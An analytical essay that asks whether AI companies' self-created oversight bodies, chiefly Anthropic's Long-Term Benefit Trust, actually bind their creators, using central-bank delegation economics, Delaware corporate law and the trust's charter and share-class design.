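# Do AI Companies' Self-Created Oversight Bodies Bind Them, or Only Move the Commitment Problem?

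## The commitment problem and the bodies AI companies have set up

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have set up oversight bodies, which are boards, trusts or committees meant to check the company's own decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a trust that elects most of its directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and a committee of that foundation can stop the release of a model. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for an outside board that can overrule it on what users may post. An oversight body's creator is the group of people who set it up and are supposed to submit to it, usually founders, executives and controlling shareholders. They design their own restraint and usually keep some way of changing it.

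### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which tied safety measures to what its models could do. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance, would need stricter security than a weaker one. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme implied a temporary halt to training more powerful models whenever safety work fell behind, and wrote in the policy that "we commit to pause the scaling" (Anthropic, 2023).

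Suppose a company promised in 2023 not to release a dangerous model until protections were ready. Now tests on a new model show danger, the protections need another six months, a rival has just released something better, and investors are waiting for growth. Making the promise required almost no sacrifice and earned the company some trust. Keeping it would now mean falling further behind the rival and disappointing investors, and the company has already enjoyed much of the benefit. This is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when keeping it will later be worse for the company than breaking it. Economists call the underlying pattern time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best for its maker when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A founder can make the promise sincerely in 2023 and, with the same values, prefer to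 break it three years later. Outsiders can foresee this and discount the promise from the start, even when the company really would have kept it.

Anthropic rewrote the promise before any such day arrived. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause and turned some of the stricter protections into recommendations for the whole industry. The company's main reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),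 in force since July, it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It still commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety and it has yet to match them.

Whether the rewrite is a case of time inconsistency depends on how one reads it. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned that governments had moved slowly, that tests of dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results, and that no single company could meet the highest security standards. Williams and Freund largely accept this case, and think it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. Someone who had relied on the promise could answer that a race with rivals was exactly the situation in which a pause would have mattered, and that anyone could have foreseen it in 2023. Anthropic evidently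 did foresee it to some degree, since the first version had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, and the second let the company lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a comparable clause, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, but promises to announce any such adjustment publicly and to check that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

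A sensible revision and a convenient one look much alike from outside. This makes oversight bodies hard to judge, because a body that blocked every revision would be a bad one. A promise can also fail without anyone breaking it. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own observation that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since the declaration would trigger expensive protections or a pause. The company could avoid both by deciding that a test result doesn't mean what it seems to mean.

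The rewrite led some people who had taken the commitment as binding to lose trust in the company's other commitments. A company that changes a bare policy loses mainly trust, and an oversight body is an attempt to give it more to lose. If the company abolishes, rewrites, restaffs or ignores the body, it could lose money and time as well as trust, and face legal risk.

The relocation critique of this hope is that handing a promise to a new body moves the temptation to break it to the decision whether to keep and obey that body. Founders who badly want to release a model will also want to get rid of trustees who object. The argument comes from monetary economics. McCallum (1995) argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for going back on a plan. Applying this argument to companies is an inference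 that could be wrong, because founders work under laws they did not write and cannot repeal.

### The law a company works under

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law decides much of what follows. A board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. It chooses the chief executive and normally acts by majority vote. Shareholders elect the directors, and under Delaware's *General Corporation Law* the holders of a majority of the voting shares can, with some exceptions, remove any director without giving a reason. When Anthropic announced its trust, it explained that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors all belong to shareholders, which pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests.

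A company can, however, divide its shares into classes with different rights. Its charter, the founding document it files with the state, may let only one class elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of common stock. Only one is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

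| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no vote on general matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
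| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust picks four of the seven directors and the founders' votes decide the other three, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* A holder of 50.1% of the votes could dismiss an ordinary board. But the founders cannot use their votes to dismiss the trust's four directors without cause, so they would have to persuade the trust or change the charter.

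To change a charter, the board normally proposes an amendment, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock then approve it. Because the board has to act first, whoever elects the board also has some control over changes to the charter. The Delaware Code gives minorities some protection by letting a class of stock vote separately on an amendment that would damage its special rights. A charter may also require a supermajority, a share of votes well above half, and only the same supermajority can remove that requirement. Otherwise a bare majority could delete the clause and then do what it had prevented.

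Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's commercial arm has been one since October 2025. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional company may favour other groups only to the extent that this benefits shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, and a Delaware court ruled in July 2026 that they need not maximise shareholder value even when control of the company changes hands (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026).

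Room to act is much weaker than an obligation that somebody can enforce. Under the Delaware Code, these directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. They meet their duty to shareholders if their balancing of interests is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that balancing, and they must hold between them at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed many more investors to sue, but gave no such right to people whom a model might harm. A company can also drop its public benefit status more easily than before, because, as Cooley notes, Delaware abolished the supermajority vote for adopting or dropping it in 2020.

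Anthropic's trust has a similar gap, because it exists for the long-term benefit of humanity but the general public can't enforce it. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else has to sue. Under Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), the trust's terms can appoint a person to do so. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside lawyers, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

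A nonprofit has no shareholders. It holds its assets for a charitable purpose, and the people it is meant to benefit are usually too many and too loosely defined to go to court themselves. American states therefore rely on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce that purpose by investigating charities and suing their directors on the public's behalf. An attorney general may well choose not to act, but the nonprofit's creator did not appoint this official and cannot dismiss them. This makes a nonprofit parent fundamentally different from a trust that only the company and its shareholders can take to court.

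### Four kinds of body

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, replacing a committee it had written into its investment documents in 2021. The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a business underneath it. The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

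Company committees are part of a company's board. OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and the committee can now halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds through a separate trust, began taking cases in 2020. It makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up. It deals with speech on social media, so it is relevant to AI companies only by analogy.

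### Four ways to undo a body

The most direct way for a company to escape an oversight body's control is to abolish the body. This is easy if the body was created by a board resolution, as committees usually are, because the board can ordinarily undo that with a later resolution. If the body's power comes from a class of shares, the company has to amend its charter.

A creator can instead keep the body and rewrite its rules to reduce its powers. The body's name stays the same and continues to reassure outsiders. Anthropic's lawyers built a lawful way to do this into the trust in 2023, by letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe against the trustees. Wanting a failsafe is reasonable for an untried institution, but this one is also the kind of exit that the relocation critique predicts.

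An oversight body's members can be replaced without changing its rules. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Finally, a company can ignore the advice of a body it created, or withhold the money, staff and information its members need to make decisions. The body's formal power, what the documents allow it to do, then differs from its effective power, what it can do without being reversed. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Both exceptions are sensible, but management could also use them to keep information from the trustees, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker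 that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it has to make so little public.

A creator who wants out will take the easiest of these routes, so a body is about as strong as its protection against that route. A charter clause that makes abolition nearly impossible doesn't stop the creator from withholding the resources the body needs. A constituency, meaning a group outside the body that gains from its survival and can make it harder to remove, might obstruct several routes at once. Employees, investors, customers and attorneys general could all play this role, though they may instead side with the creator.

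The evidence is uneven. Economic models can identify when delegation adds anything, given assumptions about how hard it is to reverse. Founding documents show what formal powers trustees have and who may amend them, but not whether trustees would ever use them. The best evidence on effective power under real pressure is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but that is a single case involving a very particular group of people. OpenAI's later dealings with two state attorneys general test whether an outsider can make delegation harder to undo. The operating records of safety committees and of Meta's board cover ordinary years, but they are hard to interpret because a committee that never objects may be powerless or may have won its arguments in private. Older companies with foundation owners or independent boards offer decades of experience, but in industries where a six-month delay mattered much less.

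## What economic theory says about handing a promise to a new body

McCallum's argument comes from a debate about central banks, which set a country's interest rates and manage its money. By 1997 dozens of countries had made their central banks independent of the government, and economists defended the change partly on grounds of time inconsistency. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, gives the usual example. A central bank promises low inflation so that unions and employers will agree to small wage rises. Once they have signed, the bank can let prices rise faster than it promised, which lowers unemployment for a while. Unions can foresee this, so they ask for large rises from the start, and the country gets higher inflation without the fall in unemployment.

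Economists call it discretion when a policymaker chooses whatever looks best at each moment, and they call the resulting extra inflation an inflationary bias. One proposed cure was to give the decision to someone with different incentives. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, traces this idea to Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. Under later proposals, including one by Carl Walsh in 1995, the government would sign a contract that penalised the banker for inflation. McCallum aimed his criticism at these contracts.

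### McCallum's two fallacies

One of the two beliefs McCallum disputes is that a central bank will give in to temptation unless some device prevents it. He argues that how strongly a bank reacts to booms and recessions need not affect how fast it creates money on average. A bank can loosen policy in a slump and tighten it in a boom without producing more inflation over the years, so it need not give up flexibility to be trustworthy.

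McCallum, in *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, a 1996 conference commentary, argues that thoughtful central bankers don't try to lower unemployment through surprise inflation, even though no law stops them. He accepts that they would like lower unemployment than the economy can sustain, and suggests that American policymakers would prefer an average rate of 4 to 4.5% to one of 5.5 to 6% if it carried no risk of inflation. But they can work out that the public will not keep making the same mistake, so they would gain nothing by attempting surprises year after year.

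The historical support for this is mixed. McCallum himself points out that from the start of 1974 until late 1980, the US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at least three percentage points below the level given by the Taylor rule, a well-known formula. He thinks this happened because some important central banks had not yet accepted that inflation depended on their policy. So good sense can replace a formal restraint, but it may take a long time to develop.

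The other belief, that a contract between the government and the central bank removes the temptation, is mistaken because the government enforces the contract. Suppose a government signs a contract in January that fines the central banker for inflation. By June employers have fixed wages for the year, and the government would now gain from a burst of unexpected inflation. The banker will not supply it while the fine stands, but the government can waive the fine, rewrite the contract or find a more accommodating banker. Anyone negotiating wages in January can foresee this. McCallum concludes that we should treat the government and its central bank as one entity. Splitting that entity in two does not give it a way to bind itself if it had none before.

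Together, the two points imply that delegation can do little to solve the commitment problem. A government disciplined enough to leave the contract alone could have kept the original promise, and an undisciplined one will break the contract too. McCallum restates both points in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1996; journal version 1997) and again concludes that contracts only relocate the problem. He describes the missing commitment device as "tangible", which fits his view that a central bank's own good sense can substitute for a formal device.

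### The argument in numbers

A small model makes it clear what McCallum's argument depends on. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. The government's payoff is

θ(π − πᵉ) − π²/2

The first term is the benefit of surprising people, and θ (theta) measures how much the government values it. The second term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises.

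If θ is 2, a little more inflation benefits the government at a rate of 2 and does harm at a rate of π, whatever people expect. The government therefore raises inflation until π = 2. People know this and expect 2. Because inflation doesn't surprise them, the first term is zero and the government's payoff is −2.

Now the government hands the decision to a banker who always chooses zero inflation. If people trust the arrangement, they expect zero, and the payoff rises to 0. But the government can then overrule the banker and choose 2, for a payoff of 2 × 2 − 2²/2 = 2. In general, the government gains θ²/2 by overruling the banker.

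| Situation when θ = 2 | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No banker | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Government leaves the banker alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government overrules the banker at no cost | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Government overrules the banker at a cost of 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

If the government loses nothing by overruling the banker, it will do so, people will expect it to, and the payoff falls back to −2. McCallum is right about this case. If the government would lose more than 2 by overruling the banker, it does better not to, and people are right to expect zero inflation. This result requires both the banker's dislike of inflation and a loss to the government from overruling.

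But suppose an election approaches after people have agreed their wages, and θ rises from 2 to 3. The gain from overruling is now 3²/2 = 4.5, so a cost of 3, which was enough before, no longer protects the banker. Because the gain grows with the square of θ, a moderate rise in temptation can defeat an arrangement that looked safe.

An arrangement that sometimes fails can still be worth having. Let θ be 3 in one year out of ten and 2 in the others, and keep the cost of overruling at 3. People now expect inflation of 0.3, because they know the government will overrule the banker when θ is 3. The government's average payoff is −0.48, compared with −2.16 if it had no banker.

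### From inflation to releasing a model

For an AI developer, the equivalent of surprise inflation is releasing a model that its oversight body wants to hold back. The body binds the developer only if the developer would lose more by undoing it than it would gain by releasing the model now instead of waiting.

Suppose a six-month delay would cost the creator $2 billion, while getting rid of the body would cost $3 billion in lawsuits, departing staff and lost customers. The creator accepts the delay. If a rival then launches a better product and the same delay would cost $4.5 billion, the body no longer binds the creator, even though its founding documents haven't changed. This can happen to a fast-growing company even without a rival, because a delay puts more revenue at stake as the company grows. The cost of getting rid of the body may also grow, particularly the cost of losing customers'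 trust, but not necessarily as fast.

*The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum 2010) defends independent central banks on the ground that looser policy raises output and employment within two or three months, while the inflation arrives a year or two later. Impatient policymakers therefore inflate too much, and an institution somewhat insulated from daily politics can take the longer view. Releasing an AI model can also bring revenue quickly and harm later, which is a good reason to consult people who are not responsible for this quarter's sales. But this argument does not explain what stops an impatient company from replacing those people. McCallum was objecting to proposals in Congress that included political appointment of the heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks, a move that his own 1995 argument would lead one to expect.

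The comparison between governments and AI developers is weaker in other respects. A government that nobody believes suffers immediately, because disbelief raises wages across the economy, so it has a reason to want a restraint that works. A developer that nobody believes may have trouble with recruits, customers and regulators, but that disbelief is not automatically reflected in every contract. If outsiders cannot tell a strong oversight body from a weak one, the weak one earns about as much trust and restricts its creator less.

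Central banks also make the same decision many times a year for decades. McCallum's hope that policymakers will restrain themselves depends on this repetition, because he argues only that exploiting surprises fails on average. A developer might face just one or two releases that are both extremely profitable and extremely dangerous. If its leaders think one of these will decide the race with their rivals, they have less reason to protect their reputation.

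*"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years* (Stokey, 2002) notes that an incentive to mislead is unsurprising when a government and its public want different things. The original examples, published by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, are astonishing because everybody seems to share the same objectives and the plan still unravels. The AI case also differs from these examples because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no connection with the developer. A developer that puts little weight on those people may never have wanted to keep its promise in the hardest case. A better commitment device won't solve this ordinary conflict of interest, because the developer has no wish to use one.

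One difference between governments and companies counts against the relocation critique. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, notes that governments are harder to hold to their promises than private parties because no authority stands above them. Founders and their trust, by contrast, are subject to courts, even if one treats the two as a single entity.

### Where the cost of reversal comes from

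McCallum's critics mostly replied that changing an institution usually involves some difficulty. Rotondi reports Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini's answer that the difficulty has to be great only for as long as existing wage contracts last. Similarly, if a developer's temptation lasts six months and removing the body takes a year, the body can bind the developer even if removing it is otherwise easy. But the temptation may return with the next model, and by then the developer may have had time to remove the body.

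Political institutions can provide such delays. Giordani and Spagnolo argue in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* that these institutions can slow the renegotiation of a central bank's mandate, reduce what a government gains from it, or prevent it. Perino cites two studies, one by Peter Moser and one by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, which found that delegation improves commitment when several parties with different interests can each veto a change. The interests must differ because requiring three signatures adds little protection if all three signatories face the same temptation.

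Legal obstacles may also matter less than they appear to. Forder criticises economists for measuring central banks' independence by reading their statutes. He calls this a "lawyerly mistake", because a rule's effect depends on the incentives around it. One well-known study found that inflation in developing countries was unrelated to central banks' legal independence but was related to how often governments replaced their governors. Forder thinks the researchers reasoned in a circle, since they kept the legal measure for rich countries, where it gave the expected answer, and used turnover for poor ones. Even so, the finding is a reason not to infer effective power from formal power. Forder also notes that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, attributes the independence of Paul Volcker, who brought American inflation down in the 1980s, to the support of Presidents Carter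 and Reagan, and independence of that kind lasts only as long as politicians want it to.

Secrecy can also make a promise easier to reverse. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, in work that Rotondi summarises, point out that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for the penalty its own contract imposes, leaving the contract in force but without effect. Other economists have shown that delegation can make a promise credible if the public can observe the terms of the delegation better than it can observe policy itself. Henrik Jensen replied that the added credibility comes from the visibility, not the delegation. For an oversight body, this means that a published rule about who may dismiss its members makes the promise more credible than a private rule would, provided that outsiders can also see when somebody changes it.

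### When a costly reversal still fails

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, granted that a government might suffer a loss by reversing delegation and asked how much this would help. In his model, which Rotondi sets out in full, the government announces a penalty on the central banker for inflation. It can change the penalty after people have formed their expectations, but it then suffers a loss that rises with the square of the change. If the government and the public interact only once, the prospect of this loss lowers inflation, but eliminates it only if the loss is so large that the government cares about nothing else.

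Now suppose the situation repeats, and people trust the government until it surprises them, then expect the worst for one period. The government will keep its promise if losing that trust next period matters more to it than the gain from cheating now. The table shows the results when each of the model's four parameters is 1, so that changing the penalty has a real but limited downside.

| | No delegation | Delegation that is costly to reverse |
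|---|---|---|
| Inflation when people distrust the government | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gain from cheating once | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Loss next period from distrust | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weight the government must give next period for zero inflation to be credible | At least 50% | At least 83% |

Delegation cuts the gain from cheating by two thirds and the punishment by four fifths. The punishment shrinks because the cost of reversing the delegation keeps inflation fairly low even after people stop trusting the government. A government that gives next period a weight of 70% could therefore sustain zero inflation through its own reputation, but not after delegating. Jensen concludes that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged, and only when reversing the delegation costs nothing.

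A developer's oversight body could have the same side effect. Customers who learn that a company has broken a safety promise might react less strongly if a respected board is still in place, because they assume the board will prevent the worst. The company would then have less to fear from breaking the promise. The body can still be useful under Jensen's result, since inflation of 0.2 is much better than inflation of 1 for a government too impatient to keep its word unaided. Costly delegation improves the bad outcome but makes the best one harder to reach, and which effect matters more depends on how trustworthy the creator already was.

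Rotondi objects that Jensen lets only the government have a reputation. A central banker can build one too, by announcing an inflation target and hitting it. If the public trusts the banker, high but not prohibitive costs of reversal can be enough. This suggests choosing oversight body members who have their own reputations to protect. But a new body has no reputation for refusing its creator, because it has never done so.

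### Commitments with a price of exit

Overruling the body would sometimes be the right thing to do, although the discussion so far treats it as a failure. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann published a model that allows for such cases. A government appoints a banker with a strong dislike of inflation but can still dismiss the banker if it accepts some loss to itself. Dismissal would be worth that loss only in an extreme shock. The banker can foresee this, and so in an extreme shock gives the government some of what it wants.

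In the earlier example, θ is 3 and the government faces a cost of 3 for stepping in. If the banker insists on zero inflation, the government gains 4.5 by stepping in, which is more than the cost. If the banker allows inflation of 0.6, that gain falls to 2.88, which is less than the cost, so the government doesn't step in and the banker stays in office. An outsider would see a perfect record of independence, even though the threat of dismissal had changed the banker's decision.

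Lohmann's option is attractive if most people would want an exception in the extreme cases, such as a severe slump. A developer's temptations may not follow that pattern. A much more capable model may bring in more revenue and also be able to do more harm, so the creator could gain most from overruling the body when the body has most reason to object. Anthropic's trust has an exit of this general kind, which is hard to use because it takes a supermajority of shareholders to rewrite the trust. A creator that wants to leave badly enough can use such an exit whether or not it has a good reason.

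Perino finds a better argument for delegation by accepting McCallum's premise. In this model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project, but would prefer not to pay once the work is done. It can write the promise into law and choose how costly the law is to pass, for example by using a constitutional amendment instead of an administrative rule. Repealing the law costs as much as passing it. If repeal costs 10 and each unit of payment costs the government one unit, the firm can believe a promise of 8 but not one of 12. The government can also let an official decide the payment, but overruling the official costs the same as repealing the law, so delegation has no built-in advantage.

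If everybody knows from the start what the project is worth, the official adds nothing, and McCallum is right. But if its value becomes clear only later, and no law can list every possibility, a fixed payment encourages the firm to put effort into projects that have turned out to be nearly worthless. An official who shares the government's original aims, and has no wish to cheat the firm, can offer less in those cases. Strong protection then no longer locks the government into bad payments. Perino proves that the government will therefore make delegation harder to reverse than it would make a fixed promise. Delegation "does not improve commitment per se", in Perino's words, but it makes the government more willing to commit.

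This fits the developer's situation fairly well. In 2023 nobody could write a rule that anticipated every ambiguous test result, and Anthropic gave such ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its promise to pause. A body that can tell good reasons for a revision from convenient ones would let a company stay flexible without making the decision itself. The company could then reasonably make that body very hard to remove. If the company gives the body wide discretion but can easily dismiss it, the company keeps its flexibility without committing itself.

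Perino's result holds only if the official is free of the government's temptation and responds at least somewhat to new information. If the official ignores new information, delegation does no better than a fixed law. Members of an oversight body might not meet these conditions if they own the company's shares or hear about its models only from its managers.

### The comparison with a bare promise

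An oversight body strengthens a promise only if the developer would lose more by undoing the body than by breaking the promise alone. Suppose a developer would lose trust worth 1 by breaking a published promise and trust worth 3 by undoing the body that guards it. If the developer would gain less than 1 from breaking the promise, it will keep the promise even without the body. If it would gain more than 3, it will break the promise even with the body in place. The body changes the outcome only when the gain is between 1 and 3. If both losses are 1, the body changes nothing and the relocation critique is correct.

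The body can even make the commitment problem worse. Breaking a promise published under the company's own name is conspicuous, but replacing two committee members may attract little notice. If replacing them harms the company less than openly breaking the promise would, the company has gained an easier way out.

Perino takes a similar condition from Jensen's model, in which delegation does nothing unless whoever delegates would lose more by overriding the official than by breaking their word directly. This is better treated as a minimum requirement, because Jensen also finds that making delegation harder to reverse can weaken the punishment for cheating. Nobody can observe these losses directly, but the available evidence includes who has to agree to a change, how long it takes, what creators have lost when they tried it, and what companies without such bodies lost when they broke similar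 promises. That evidence can be used to test the claim that an oversight body adds commitment only if its creator would lose more by undoing it through the easiest route available than by breaking the same promise made without one.

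## What founding documents show: who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two documents determine who must agree before anyone can abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, narrow its powers or replace its trustees. One is the company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, which anyone can order from the State of Delaware. The other is the trust agreement, which governs the trustees and which Anthropic kept private after setting up the trust in 2023.

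### The design of 2023

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to people who have no dealings with the company. Customers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but the general public can't charge a company for the risks it creates. Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement that public benefit status allowed directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

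That stockholder is the trust, which holds Class T stock, used mainly to elect and remove directors. As Morley and colleagues describe the plan, the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It also created a board seat for its newer investors, so they would still have their own director once the trust had its majority.

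A gradual start is reasonable for an experiment, because it let the company see how trustees behaved before they had chosen enough directors to dismiss its chief executive. It also meant that the founders gave up little control in 2023 and promised to give up much more later, and time inconsistency makes that kind of promise hard to keep.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But trustees must also ensure that Anthropic balances this purpose with shareholders' financial interests, so a trustee who made the company give up a very profitable product for a tiny gain in safety might be doing the job badly.

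Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with no financial interest in the company. From then on, the trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, but they make the choice themselves. So if the founders dislike a trustee, only the other trustees can dismiss that person.

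The founders helped choose the first trustees, and their influence may last, since people often pick successors they agree with. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that relying on five individuals is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role might help preserve the company's mission, or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

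Morley and colleagues list three routes to a significant change in the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the shareholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, but only until the trust gains the power to elect most of the directors.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders votes for it, whether or not the trustees agree.

The time limit on the second route makes sense because, once trustees choose most of the directors, an agreement between the two groups is close to the trustees agreeing with themselves, and they could use it to enlarge their own powers. The same three routes apply to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. This is good design, because anyone wanting to weaken the trust would otherwise start with whichever document was easiest to amend.

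The third route is the failsafe against the trustees. It requires a supermajority that grows as the trust gains directors, on the theory that the company will have less need to experiment and more at stake. Protection therefore rises with the temptation to undo the trust until the trust has its full powers. After that, the threshold stops rising, but the revenue at stake in a delayed release may keep growing.

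Enforcement is a weaker part of the design because only the company and its larger long-term shareholders can enforce the trust. They could sue trustees who disregarded shareholders' interests. But if the trustees were too timid, someone who feared an unsafe model could do nothing in court without the company's help or enough stock.

### What the charter answered in 2024

The failsafe attracted most of the early criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The post also objected that Anthropic used the trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, without showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. This was a fair complaint, because the public did not know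 what share of the votes the failsafe required, and a 55% threshold is very different from a 95% one.

Later that year, Zach Stein-Perlman ordered the charter and its past versions from Delaware and shared them (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about these documents, quotes a clause that gives two ways to get the shareholder votes needed for a change. The first requires approval from the founders, holders of at least half the shares from the 2021 funding round, and holders of at least 75% of the votes belonging to later investors' preferred stock, the kind of share that investors in private companies usually hold. The second requires 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own shares and investors' non-voting stock.

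Investors could not use the first way without the founders. The second required 85% of the votes, so holders of slightly more than 15% could block it. Non-voting stock didn't count, so large strategic investors with no votes couldn't help reach that threshold. If this clause was the failsafe, an ordinary majority of shareholders could not have overruled the trust, and the strongest version of the criticism was wrong.

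But this clause may not have been the failsafe. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* says Anthropic's public description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the clause, and suggests that it might refer to the trust agreement instead. Two years later, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reached a similar view in *Anthropic's corporate structure* after reading a newer version of the charter. loops found no provision that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

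The charter implied that the trust was party to a voting agreement, a second private document that made the trust's position harder to judge. The agreement might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways, as loops noted. It may be harmless, but if it required the trust to elect people from a list drawn up by the founders, the trust would have the same Class T rights on paper as if it could choose freely.

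Anthropic kept these terms private until late. On 22 October 2026, four days before the company filed for its stock market listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Research on delegation suggests that this secrecy weakened the commitment whatever the terms were. Outsiders can't rely on a threshold they don't know, or notice if somebody lowers it.

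*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that, under the charter, one step in the growth of the trust's power depended on when the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. It also cites an estimate that the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The board thus had some say in when it would lose control, although the four-year limit restricted how long it could wait. Anthropic had also reworded its public purpose, which Willison found was originally the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The change seems innocent, but it shows that the owners of a public benefit corporation can change its stated purpose.

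### The rules since the listing

The stock market listing gave Anthropic's founders an opportunity to renegotiate control of the company. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate matters (The Information, *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). The resulting Class F shares carry 50.1% of general votes, even when Anthropic sells more stock to the public.

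The founders can direct the Class F vote only if a majority of them agree, which means four if there are seven founders. Otherwise, the vote follows the split among the ordinary Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that Class F disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

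The trust also holds one Class T share, which has no expiry date. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the directors elected by this share as a majority of the authorised members of the board. That wording should make it harder to outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats for other people, because it refers to a majority of all the seats.

| | Design announced in 2023 | After the November 2026 listing |
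|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven, with an extra check on one |
| Who elects the rest | Shareholders, including newer investors with their own seat | A general vote in which the founders hold a majority |
| Who chooses trustees | The company at first, then the trustees after consulting it | The trustees by majority vote, after notifying a board committee |
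| Trustees' terms | One year | One year, renewable without limit |
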